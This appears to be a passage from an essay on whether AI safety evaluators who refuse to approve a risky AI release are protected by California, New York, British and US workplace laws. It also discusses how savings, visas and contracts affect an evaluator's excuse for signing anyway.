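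A track inspector's authorisation serves the same purpose as the evaluator's sign-off. If she thought there was a 5% chance that a rail would break under the next train, nobody would expect her to let the train through just because the rail would probably hold. Congress evidently thought that such an inspector should not have to choose between the passengers' safety and her wages. The same principle seems to apply to software, though an evaluator's 5% estimate is usually less well founded than an inspector's, because engineers have nearly two centuries of experience with rail failures.

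General laws can protect refusal, as they do in California and New York. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which SB 53 leaves in force, forbids employers from punishing people for refusing to take part in something that would break a statute or regulation. It might therefore protect an evaluator who refuses to approve a release that would violate SB 53 because the company had ignored its own published framework. New York's Labor Law goes further by protecting people who refuse to take part in an activity that they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it is legal.

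British law may also help. An employer cannot lawfully dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect herself "or other persons" from a danger she reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook food he thought unfit to eat, and an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" could include the public.

Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of killing ten members of the public, the release would break no law, and the company dismisses the evaluator purely for leaving the form blank. Her position would vary a good deal:

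| Law | Would it protect her refusal? |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No |
| California's Labor Code, section 1102.5 | No, because the release is legal |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | No, though it would protect an email giving her reasons |
| EU whistleblower rules | No |
| US rule on workplace danger | No, because she is not in danger herself |
| New York's Labor Law | Probably, if her belief in the danger is reasonable |
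| Britain's Employment Rights Act | Possibly, if she reasonably thinks the danger is imminent |

In some hazardous industries, workers have stop-work authority, the power to halt other people's work as well as their own. American rules for offshore drilling require companies to let anyone on a rig stop work or decline a task, "without fear of reprisal", when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Companies must also name the person who can decide that it is safe to resume.

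The evaluator's company already has part of such a system, because its rules forbid a release without a sign-off. It lacks a promise not to punish her and a rule about what happens after she refuses. If her manager can take the form to someone else, her refusal only delays the release. A good rule would send the dispute to a named executive, who would have to read her report before overruling her and sign the decision.

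Formal authority to stop unsafe work is not enough to prevent a disaster. Before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, Transocean, which owned the drilling rig, told its crew that any of them could stop an unsafe job, but nobody stopped the work in time. The crew may not have understood the danger, so the disaster doesn't prove that they were afraid to use that authority.

### Who has the most to lose

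Many engineers at leading AI companies earn high salaries and could find other jobs quickly. For them, losing a job may mean a few unpleasant months and less wealth. That is a real loss, but it is hard to say that it leaves them without a reasonable alternative. A factory worker with no savings and three children, whose foreman tells her to ship a faulty heater, has a much stronger excuse, even though she would lose far less money.

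An average loss can hide this difference. The evaluator's average loss of $20,000 would be the same for anyone holding her shares. But the worst case would only disappoint an evaluator with $1 million in the bank, while it would bankrupt one who has borrowed against her shares to pay for her parents' care. What we can fairly ask of each depends on how bad the worst case would be for them, as well as on the average loss.

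Immigration status can matter more than money. A foreign engineer on an H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. If her children are at school in California, a large salary does little to make that deadline less frightening. Widder and colleagues found that worries about immigration status stopped some engineers from acting on their concerns.

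Few companies build the most advanced AI, so a bad reference from one may hurt an engineer's chances at several others. The federal bill would forbid blacklisting, but a rejected applicant seldom learns what a former manager said on the phone. Contracts can also keep people out of work. Some DeepMind staff in Britain have had agreements not to join a competitor for six months or a year, during which Google kept paying them, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Google πληρώνει υπαλλήλους στην ΑΙ για να μην εργάζονται*, which relays a report by Business Insider. A researcher with such an agreement can argue that refusing might interrupt her career, but not that it would leave her penniless.

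Engineers can control some of this. Carlsmith tried to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic. An evaluator who has earned a large salary for five years could have saved enough to live on for six months. If she spent all the money on holidays instead, she is partly to blame for being unable to afford to refuse. It would be unfair to blame a colleague who had sent the money to relatives.

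The law does not always give the most protection to the people with the most to lose. California's SB 53 covers permanent evaluators but not contractors who test models by the hour, even though a contractor may have lower pay and no shares, and is often easier to dismiss. If an evaluator and a contractor approve the same unsafe agent, the contractor has the better excuse, partly because California law gave her less help in refusing.

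### What a right to refuse would do to the excuse

Suppose New York's rule applied everywhere and an evaluator dismissed for refusing had a three-in-four chance of recovering her losses. Her average loss from refusing would fall from $20,000 to $5,000, plus the strain of a lawsuit. If she signed anyway, fear of losing her shares would be a much weaker excuse. Her moral duty would not change, but the law would make it easier to perform.

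A legal right to refuse would also weaken the claim that refusing achieves nothing. The evaluator's manager can replace her signature only if someone else is willing to sign, and her colleagues would have the same right to refuse. If the right raised her chance of blocking the release from 5% to 15%, refusing would become the safer choice in the earlier example of the careless successor.

A right to refuse would not affect every excuse. A statute would not help someone who freezes in front of her manager to speak, though it may make her less afraid beforehand. The right also might not change what most people do. If evaluators behaved like Grzyb and Dolinski's subjects, most of whom obeyed despite knowing they could leave, a new right would produce few extra refusals and would weaken the excuses of those who signed.

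A law that protects engineers who refuse substantially weakens the excuse of those who deploy only if the protection works in practice. This can be harsh on engineers who have real protection but still can't bring themselves to use it. If courts take three years to decide a case, or nobody in the industry will hire a person who has sued, engineers who refuse still lose nearly as much as they did before the law, and the excuse remains nearly as strong. An executive who tells an evaluator that she was always free to refuse should be able to name somebody who refused and still works at the company.
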